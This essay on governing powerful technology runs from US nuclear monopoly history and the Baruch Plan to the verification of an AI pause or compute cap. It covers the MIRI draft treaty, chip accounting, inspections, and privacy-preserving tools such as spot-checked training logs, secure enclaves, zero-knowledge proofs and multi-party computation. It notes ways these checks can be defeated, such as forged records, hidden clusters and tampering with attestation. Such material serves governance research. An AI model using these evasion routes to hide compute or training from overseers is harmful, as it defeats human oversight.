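Critics attacked the Commission's safety rules throughout the 1960s, and in October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that broke up the agency. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Another new agency took over the rest of the Commission's work and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

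The separation may not have lasted. Three serving officials told E&E News that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House (*How the NRC lost its independence*). In June 2025 President Trump fired a commissioner who had spoken up for the agency's independence, which no president had done before. ProPublica obtained records of a meeting at which an official named Cohen, now the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, said, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do."

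### The plan for international ownership

In 1946 the United States also considered giving its monopoly to an international body. A panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote the main proposal, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Making nuclear fuel for power stations and making it for bombs involve much the same work. If countries merely promise not to build bombs, everyone else has to trust them.
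2. Inspectors can't remove the need for trust. A single enrichment plant would need about 300 of them, good scientists wouldn't want the job, and people who only inspect will fall behind the people who invent.
3. Countries that run such plants will suspect one another, and fear will lead some of them to cheat.
4. An international authority should therefore own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself, while licensing safer work to countries and companies.

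Giving the authority the sole legal right to run enrichment plants would have made cheating much easier to recognize, because anyone else's plant would have been a violation and inspectors wouldn't have had to prove what it was for. The authority would also have spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would have faced other countries that had plants too.

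The panel wanted to centralize only what security required, but where it drew the line depended partly on "denatured" fuel that supposedly couldn't be used in a bomb. According to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Manhattan Project scientists met within two weeks of the report's publication to review how much safety denaturing offered. The kind of denaturing the panel had in mind turned out to be impossible.

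The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Punishment for violators would be guaranteed, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect them. The Soviet Union responded by proposing that countries destroy all bombs within three months, before a control system was in place, and that the veto remain. In December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

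Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think any one of several causes might have been enough for the Baruch Plan to fail. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, which would have told the Americans what they most wanted to know before they gave up anything important. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Many American officials saw no urgency because they expected their monopoly to last for years. One war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

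Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which sites to attack in the Soviet Union.

### The treaty that came instead

Governments settled for partial controls. In 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons, a dual role somewhat like that of the former US Atomic Energy Commission. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

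The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any, and in return get a right to civilian nuclear technology. They must also accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, whereas the five choose which civilian sites to open to inspection.

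Under safeguards, a country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration by measuring the material, sealing containers and installing cameras. They aim to notice if a "significant quantity" goes missing, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and to do so within about a month if the material is nearly ready for use in a bomb. These checks did little to reveal undeclared material. Iraq ran a secret weapons program that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War, and since 1997 the IAEA has asked countries to accept broader inspections.

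India has always objected to the two classes and never joined. Neither did Israel or Pakistan, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### How much credit does the monopoly deserve?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no private group is known to have had one. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Five of the nine tested their first bombs between 1945 and 1964, and the other four acquired theirs in the six decades since. South Africa also built six bombs but later dismantled them.

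The American monopoly itself probably did little to limit the number of nuclear states. The Soviet Union and Britain both tested bombs while the 1946 Act was in full force. Secrecy failed partly because of spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and partly because of the US government's own mistakes. In August 1945 it published a semi-technical account of the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. American censors then cut a reference to an unexpected problem with the Hanford reactors from the second edition, and Soviet officials noticed the cut when they compared the two editions.

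The difficulty of making fissile material, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan all seem to have done more than state control to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Deterrence and luck may also be a large part of why there has been no nuclear war. State control did not restrain the states that had the bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe count fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

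### What secrecy cost

Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, shows that scientists and officials disagreed about the secrecy policy from the start. Some of the policy's worst effects had little to do with foreign spies.

In the 1940s, government doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, nearly all without their informed consent. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered officials to keep secret any document about human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The full story came out only in the 1990s.

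The Commission began testing bombs in Nevada in 1951. After fallout damaged photographic film, it started warning Kodak and other manufacturers before tests, but it did not warn families whose children drank contaminated milk. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that the Nevada fallout would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers. Publicity eventually helped. Walker describes how expert committees lowered their recommended radiation limits after fallout became a public controversy, and the Commission adopted the new limits in 1961.

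In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had relied on unclassified sources, but the government argued that the information was restricted data anyway. A judge blocked publication for six months. The government dropped the case when a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so no higher court decided whether "born secret" is constitutional. The question matters to AI researchers because a similar law could make an algorithm secret as soon as someone thought of it.

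The effect on civilian nuclear power is harder to judge. Companies told Congress in 1953 that they couldn't make progress without access to the government's data, so the monopoly probably delayed the industry by some years. The fallout controversy later made people suspicious of reactors too. But reactors were expensive, and investors might have hesitated even if the government had been entirely open.

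### One person's decision

An American president can order a nuclear attack without any other official's agreement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

The president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons began as a safety measure. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the Truman administration kept nearly all the bombs in civilian hands because it feared that the military would use them too soon. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military took custody of most of them, but the president kept sole authority to use them, and with it the power to kill millions.

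The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the power to start a nuclear war alone changed the presidency as a whole. Once presidents had that power, it seemed natural for them to make lesser decisions about war alone and in secret, and Congress largely let them. Wills may blame the bomb too much, since the Cold War would have strengthened the presidency without it. Still, Congress has never required a second person's consent to a nuclear attack.

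### Uranium and model weights

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit on one ordinary hard drive. AI chips are scarce physical objects, like uranium, but the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by roughly two-thirds a year. If bomb designers had made progress at that rate, the plutonium needed for a bomb would have fallen from 8 kg to about 33 grams within five years, and the IAEA's accounting would have been nearly useless.

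The American government also owned nuclear technology from the beginning, so in 1946 Congress only had to transfer the Manhattan Project's property to the Commission. Private companies develop most AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. A state that wanted a similar monopoly would have to buy or seize some very large businesses.

A government that monopolized AI would also gain much more power than one that monopolized nuclear technology. Few people outside the government had any use for nuclear energy in 1946, so the public lost little when Congress restricted it. But the same AI model can teach algebra, read X-rays and find flaws in a bank's software. Separating dangerous activities from safe ones, as the Acheson-Lilienthal panel did for nuclear energy, would therefore be far harder, and whoever owned the dangerous part would control a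 great deal of ordinary life.

Nuclear tests are harder to hide than AI training runs. American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet test within days, while a training run looks from outside much like any other work in a data center. But the difference is easy to exaggerate, because a country can spend years secretly making fissile material before it tests anything, as Iraq's program showed.

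### Lessons for AI

Despite these differences, the lessons about institutions carry over best to AI because they don't depend on the physics. Officials who had to promote nuclear power were poor judges of its safety, and Scientific American blames similar arrangements for the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents. Officials who could classify their own mistakes did so. There is no obvious reason to expect the people who run an AI monopoly to behave better.

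An AI treaty that made China reveal all its data centers before the United States slowed down would repeat Baruch's error in the dispute over who should disarm first. ControlAI, which campaigns for AI safety, suggests in *Cold War to Code War* that the sovereignty countries give up in arms control is largely symbolic. That underestimates what Stalin stood to lose by opening his bomb factories to inspection. The problem may be worse with AI. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, so it can accept a limit, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

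They also find some reason for hope. Serious people in Washington considered giving up the most powerful weapon in the world, which would have seemed absurd a few years earlier, and even hard-headed nationalists backed the idea. But that support faded within months, so anyone who wants an international agreement on AI would benefit from having a detailed plan ready before a crisis.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) argues that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports this, but the treaty opened for signature 22 years after Baruch's speech, when five countries already had the bomb. The delay was survivable because fissile material was so hard to make. Open-weight AI models now trail the best closed ones by only months, so partial controls on AI would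 have to come much sooner to have a similar effect.

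## How intrusive the verification of an AI pause or compute cap would be

If governments agreed to pause AI development or to cap the compute used for training, each would want proof that the others were complying. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that known data centers aren't doing forbidden training, that all newly made chips go to known data centers, and that nobody has a hidden data center. Stricter treaties also require checking that researchers aren't finding ways to train equally capable AI with fewer chips.

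### The MIRI draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and think superintelligence could wipe out humanity before anyone learns how to make it safe. Their treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

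| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
| Other training above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | The owner must register it and keep it in a monitored facility |

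The main cap is a hundredth of the old American reporting threshold. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the cap allows. People could still use those models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt safe work, such as work on self-driving cars or medicine.

Nvidia's H100 was a leading AI chip in 2023, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10^22 FLOP and two years to do 10^24, so breaking the cap with an unregistered cluster would be impractical.

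The treaty text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. A slower schedule in an appendix would cover clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and the rest by the second year. The slower schedule is more believable, since Scher and colleagues themselves expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. Owners would keep their chips, but those with fewer than 1,000 would have to move them to a shared facility and use them remotely.

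### From satellites to search warrants

The methods of checking compliance run roughly from least to most intrusive:

| Method | What it can detect | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centers | Their operators, and other heavy users of power |
| Chip accounting | Chips that disappear between the factory and the data center | Chipmakers, dealers and buyers |
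| Site inspection | AI chips inside a building | Data center operators, including armies and spy agencies |
| Workload checks | Forbidden training on known chips | AI companies, and their customers if inspectors look at content |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Researchers, technicians and officials |
| Limits on research | Work on cheaper or better training | Scientists, students and publishers |
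| Searches of private premises | Hidden chips, notes and code | Suspects, and anyone who shares their home or office |

Satellites can find a data center with about 10,000 H100s, which draws around 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling similar to that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If a government is hiding a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

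Whether satellites are enough depends on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals with caps of 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. At the chip speed that the MIRI draft assumes, a hidden cluster would break each cap in the following time:

| Cap | With 1,000 hidden H100s | With 10,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI) | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 32 years | 3.2 years |

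Governments could enforce the highest cap largely with satellites and chip records, but that cap would permit much more capable models. MIRI's cap would require governments to find clusters that satellites can't distinguish from ordinary buildings.

Chip accounting helps with this and exposes few private individuals. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to follow because few factories make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests documenting every transfer and placing inspectors and cameras in chip factories. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips between sites.

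Inspectors can immediately recognize a data center from the inside, but they can't see what its chips are doing. Distinguishing training from the use of a finished model is fairly easy with 2025 methods, because training needs much faster connections between chips. Checking that nobody is using a finished model for forbidden AI research is harder. Scher (2026) considers running automated classifiers over users' prompts and models' answers in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. That would extend inspection from a few companies to everyone who uses their products.

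The MIRI draft tries to avoid content checks by stopping AI progress before models can do much of this research. That may no longer be possible. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing most of the code added to the company's codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A treaty signed now might need content checks after all, unless privacy-preserving proofs could replace them.

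Whistleblowers are the least objectionable source of information about people, because nobody has to be watched in advance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would offer whistleblowers asylum and cancel any contract that forbids them to speak. It would also have American and Chinese officials interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics, and would track where those researchers now work.

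The research limits cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, let people train it outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Some of this work would need a monitor, and the rest would be illegal. The draft forbids countries from funding, teaching or publishing the illegal research, but does not restrict applied work such as drug discovery.

These limits are hard to enforce by watching chips. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s. Anyone could own twice that many without registering, so inspectors would have to watch the researchers. Scher lists 28 methods, including official review before publication, monitoring software on work computers, secure offices where personal phones are forbidden, and sting operations.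 Scher doesn't endorse them all, and warns that governments could use some for political repression.

The list also includes search warrants for property, files and computers, perhaps approved by an international judge whom the host country accepts. The MIRI draft provides for "challenge inspections" of suspected sites but doesn't say whether these could include homes. The host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and until then foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

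### How many organizations would have to register?

No one seems to have directly counted the organizations with more than 16 H100s, but ownership figures allow a rough estimate. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 3.36 million chips outside China belong to smaller or unknown owners.

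Suppose each of these chips is equivalent to one H100, the owners have between 16 and 100,000 each, and owners become ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in holdings. About 24,000 organizations would be above the limit. A limit of 160 H100s would reduce that number to about 2,400. If owners become only five times rarer with each tenfold increase, the figures are roughly 7,000 and 1,400. Chinese owners might add another third. The MIRI limit would therefore probably affect between 7,000 and 30,000 organizations, and a limit ten times higher would exempt 80% to 90% of them.

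Many of these organizations are far from the frontier of AI. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists research machines such as Linköping University's Berzelius, which has 752 older Nvidia chips. The true number could be higher, because the draft's definition includes other hardware that people could repurpose for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats 100 high-end gaming cards as equivalent to 33 H100s, so an animation studio with about 50 of them in one building might have to register.

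Under the higher limit, thousands of organizations could own a cluster of 160 H100s without telling anybody, and each cluster could exceed the 10^24 cap in 73 days. To keep the two-year delay, negotiators would also have to raise the cap tenfold.

### Safeguards, and the chemical-weapons precedent

The draft contains several protections against abuse:

- Inspectors can't take data or storage devices away from a training site, and a log records what they look at.
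- A researcher's home country may oversee interviews.
- No country faces more than 20 challenge inspections a year, and it must approve the inspectors.
- If the head of the technical body tightens a threshold in an emergency, the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it.

Most of these safeguards protect governments and companies better than they protect individuals. Only governments can start a dispute under the treaty, so a scientist whose work the technical body bans has no right of appeal. The body must also pass everything it learns to the United States and China unfiltered, so Chinese intelligence could end up with what a Swedish researcher said in an interview.

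The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected country can't refuse. But no member has ever used this right, as Scher notes, even though Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. Governments may fear that an accusation will damage relations or invite one in return. Routine inspections have a better record. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of the 97 production facilities that members declared.

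MIRI's version would be weaker against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because each could veto an inspection of itself. The Executive Council must agree unanimously to each challenge inspection, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention it takes three-quarters of a much larger council to stop one. Chemical violations are also easier to detect, because a trace of nerve agent is strong evidence of a violation, while a chip looks the same whatever it has computed.

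### Cheaper training and wider surveillance

At the recent rate of progress, chip limits and compute thresholds would both have to fall by about two-thirds a year to keep covering the same capabilities. The 16-chip limit would fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years, and to one gaming card a year later. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computers is the part of verification most likely to become unmanageable.

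Scher and colleagues accept this reasoning, and it is their main argument for restricting research. They also say that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. A lasting pause therefore requires either restricting research or continually extending control over the computers people own.

Restricting research might greatly slow the fall in the compute limit. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its old rate, the limit would take 25 years to fall to one H100. But the remaining researchers would probably pursue the best ideas, with help from AI, so progress might slow less than effort. If progress only halved, the limit would reach one H100 in five years.

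Supporters of a pause can fairly reply that inspections would burden few sites at first. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, many of which held ordinary servers. Inspectors who started with these sites would cover most of the world's AI compute without having to inspect universities. This is a good argument for starting inspections, but it doesn't address the worry about how far they would eventually extend.

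Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be long enough to solve alignment. The treaty they propose has no end date. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable all its large clusters, and other members could still sabotage or bomb its data centers if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. A government that wants a temporary pause should therefore insist on an expiry date before it signs.

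Scher and colleagues also argue that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power far more than their treaty would. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Anyone who expects that to happen soon has good reason to accept a lot of inspection. But the treaty would give two governments a veto over everyone else's AI, including the one Amodei considers the greatest threat. There are also alternatives to both a pause on these terms and an unrestrained race.

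### Milder schemes

On July 28, 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies (Willison later gave the number as 1,324) published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

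OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. The vagueness he disliked helped attract signatures, but it also leaves open how intrusive the tools would be. Someone could sign hoping for better satellite monitoring or for something close to the MIRI treaty.

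A limit on how fast a handful of laboratories develop AI would be more definite. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework, though a private agreement could conflict with antitrust law. Epoch AI (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most compute. Evaluators inside those five companies could check training records and the share of research done by AI. They would see trade secrets and some employees' work, but they wouldn't have to search for hidden data centers or register a university's chips.

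The main weakness of such a limit is that it wouldn't bind anyone else. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and the gap between the two countries' public models has since looked smaller on some measures. Slowing down for longer would require China to accept a similar limit. Each government would then want to know whether the other had a secret project, and evaluators inside five American companies couldn't find that out.

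## Technical means of oversight that reveal only what the overseer needs

Companies and governments would accept inspection more readily if inspectors learned only whether those inspected had kept to the rules. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that let an overseer learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. An old example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without anyone opening it.

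Trask and colleagues explain why ordinary inspection doesn't limit overseers to the information they need. Anyone who gets a copy of a document can use it for other purposes. It is also hard to share one fact without revealing others. For example, a doorman who checks the age on a driver's license also sees the address. A trusted third party can inspect the documents on everyone's behalf, but then someone has to oversee the third party.

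Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. An inspector must learn whether a company's new model stayed under the cap, without seeing its weights, its training data or the company's customers. The problem has five parts:

| Part | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | A program adds up the compute in the company's logs, but the inspector never sees the logs |
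| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the answer to the information behind it | The inspector learns "under" or "over", not the exact total |
| Input verification | The information comes from a trusted source | The logs come from the chips that did the training, and none are missing |
| Output verification | The calculation was the agreed one | The program really adds up the logs instead of always printing "under" |
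| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement without the consent of those it affects | The inspector can't switch to a question about customers |

Repeated questions can easily defeat output privacy. An inspector who may ask whether the total is below any cap they choose, as often as they like, can halve the range of possible totals with each question, so ten questions would narrow it about a thousandfold. An agreement therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as their content.

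### Commitments and spot checks

The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment. A program called a hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. If the company gives the inspector the fingerprint of its training records, it can't secretly alter the records later. But the records could have been false from the start, so the inspector also needs a way to check their accuracy.

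Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed re-running small parts of the training:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a fingerprint of the piece of the model in its memory.
2. The company keeps a full record of the run, including the data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights at regular intervals. It gives the inspector only fingerprints of this record.
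3. The inspector examines a random sample of chips, and the company must produce a record that accounts for every fingerprint found on them.
4. The company loads the real records onto a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Software there picks some segments, restarts the training from the weights at the start of each, and checks that it ends close to the recorded result. An exact match is unlikely, because of small variations in the hardware.
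5. The same cluster checks whether the run obeyed the cap, and the inspector sees only the verdict.

An overseer can check a training run by repeating a small random sample of its segments. If 1 in 1,000 segments is false, the chance that 3,000 random segments are all genuine is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the check has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. In a run of a million segments, that means repeating only 0.3% of the training. The number of segments to check for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the fraction of segments that are false, however long the run.

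But if only one of the million segments were false, 3,000 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. That hardly matters for a compute cap, since a company can't hide much compute in one segment, but it would matter a lot for a ban on training with data about pathogens, because that data might fill only a few segments.

A company could also leave part of the run out of its records, but then the fingerprints from that part on the chips would match nothing in the records. Or it could describe one long run as several short ones. Shavit would prevent this by making every run start from random weights that the company generates by a known method, so it can't secretly start from a model it has already trained.

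The number of chips inspectors must examine depends heavily on the cap. For a company with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to sample about 60 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within a month of its end. They would need to sample 771 for a run of about 10^25 FLOP, and about 24,000 for one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The method therefore suits a high cap much better than one as low as MIRI's.

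Newer systems refine the spot check. In *SciCheck* (2026), the random number that selects the segments doesn't exist until the trainer has committed to the records, so a dishonest trainer can't know in advance which segments to make genuine. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee reruns the sampled intervals, and the company that did the training gets paid only if all of them pass. Forgery is still the basic weakness. By the time Shavit wrote, researchers had already faked records that passed the original tests, and Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem.

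### Secure enclaves

Another approach is to put the company's logs and the inspector's program inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip and publishes a certificate, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
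2. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key.
3. On request, the chip signs a fingerprint of all the software running in the enclave. This is called remote attestation.
4. The company and the inspector each compare that fingerprint with one made from the public source code. They send their data only if the two match.
5. The enclave runs the program, releases the agreed answer and shuts down.

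Enclaves can also keep a model secret from its tester and the test secret from the model's owner. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). As harmless stand-ins for a secret model and test, they used a public model from 2019 and five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes, of which the computers needed only 71 seconds and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

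In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The questions came from MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. Hiding the questions from Google keeps them out of future training data. *Double Blind Evals* cites a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models.

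The trial was an advance, but it fell some way short of a treaty inspection. It tested how a model behaves and did not measure how much compute went into training it. The model was also small and ran on an H100. The largest models need many chips, and according to the report on the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between chips could leak secrets.

The protection also fails if the chip's manufacturer and the owner of the computers work together. In this trial Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust that the chipmakers wouldn't help Google. That was reasonable for a friendly test, but China would be much less willing to rely on American chipmakers in an inspection of its own laboratories. Shavit adds that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation, and therefore proposes that inspectors look for signs of tampering.

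The slowdown from running a model in an enclave is uncertain. *Double Blind Evals* cites an overhead of less than 5%. But Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (*EnclaveX*, 2026) ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one of Nvidia's H200 chips and found that it produced 35% to 63% less text per second in an enclave. The loss was smallest when the chip handled many requests at once. If training slowed by 35%, a $100 million run would need about $154 million of chip time. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts attestation itself at about 0.1% of the running time, after a one-time check of about a minute for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

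### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose you want to prove to a colorblind friend that a red ball and a green ball have different colors. The friend hides them, either swaps them or leaves them in place, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and your chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the colors differ but still can't tell which ball is red.

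A company can similarly prove that a calculation is correct without showing the inspector its secret data. It commits to the data, then answers mathematical challenges that it would almost certainly fail if the calculation were wrong. The inspector doesn't have to trust a chipmaker.

Making the proof takes far more work than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system took 388 seconds to prove that Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, had processed an input correctly, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it reveals a small sample of the model's internal values, but it lacks the usual cryptographic guarantees.

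Proving a whole training run is much harder. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say it takes too much computation to be practical for large language models, and instead prove how well the finished model performs on chosen text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations they cover took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long training lasted, but the proof doesn't show the length of the run, so the inspector in the example would still not know whether it had stayed under the cap.

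### Adding up secrets

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing one another that data. Cloud companies could use it to detect a training run split among them without building a shared database of customers.

Suppose a developer used 4, 5 and 3 units of compute at companies A, B and C, where a unit is 10^25 FLOP. Each company splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

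| | Number for A | Number for B | Number for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 4 | 17 | −9 | −4 |
| B splits 5 | −6 | 8 | 3 |
| C splits 3 | 2 | 11 | −10 |
| Sum | 13 | 10 | −11 |

Each company then announces the sum of the numbers it holds. The three sums add up to 12, so the developer used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and broke the cap. In practice the random numbers come from a huge range, so a single one reveals nothing. But any two companies could subtract their own figures from the total to find the third's. A better version, which takes more steps, would reveal only whether the total exceeded the cap. The companies would also have to recognize a customer who used different names.

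Adding a few numbers this way is fast, but running a language model is slow. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) cites about five minutes per token (a word or part of one) for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours. Most tests use much smaller models.

### Chips that check themselves

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the hardware do much of the inspector's job. A sealed case would hold each AI chip and a second processor, called a "guarantee processor", that monitors everything going in and out. Trying to open the case would erase the chip's secret keys and might destroy the chip.

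To check the cap, the guarantee processors would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, recording the compute used to produce it. They would add up the receipts as the training progressed, and the last one could be limited to showing that the model took less than 10^26 FLOP. To show that it had not also done forbidden training, the company would prove that its receipts, including those for idle time, accounted for the full capacity of its data centers. This works only for chips that inspectors know about, so somebody would still have to track chips from the factory.

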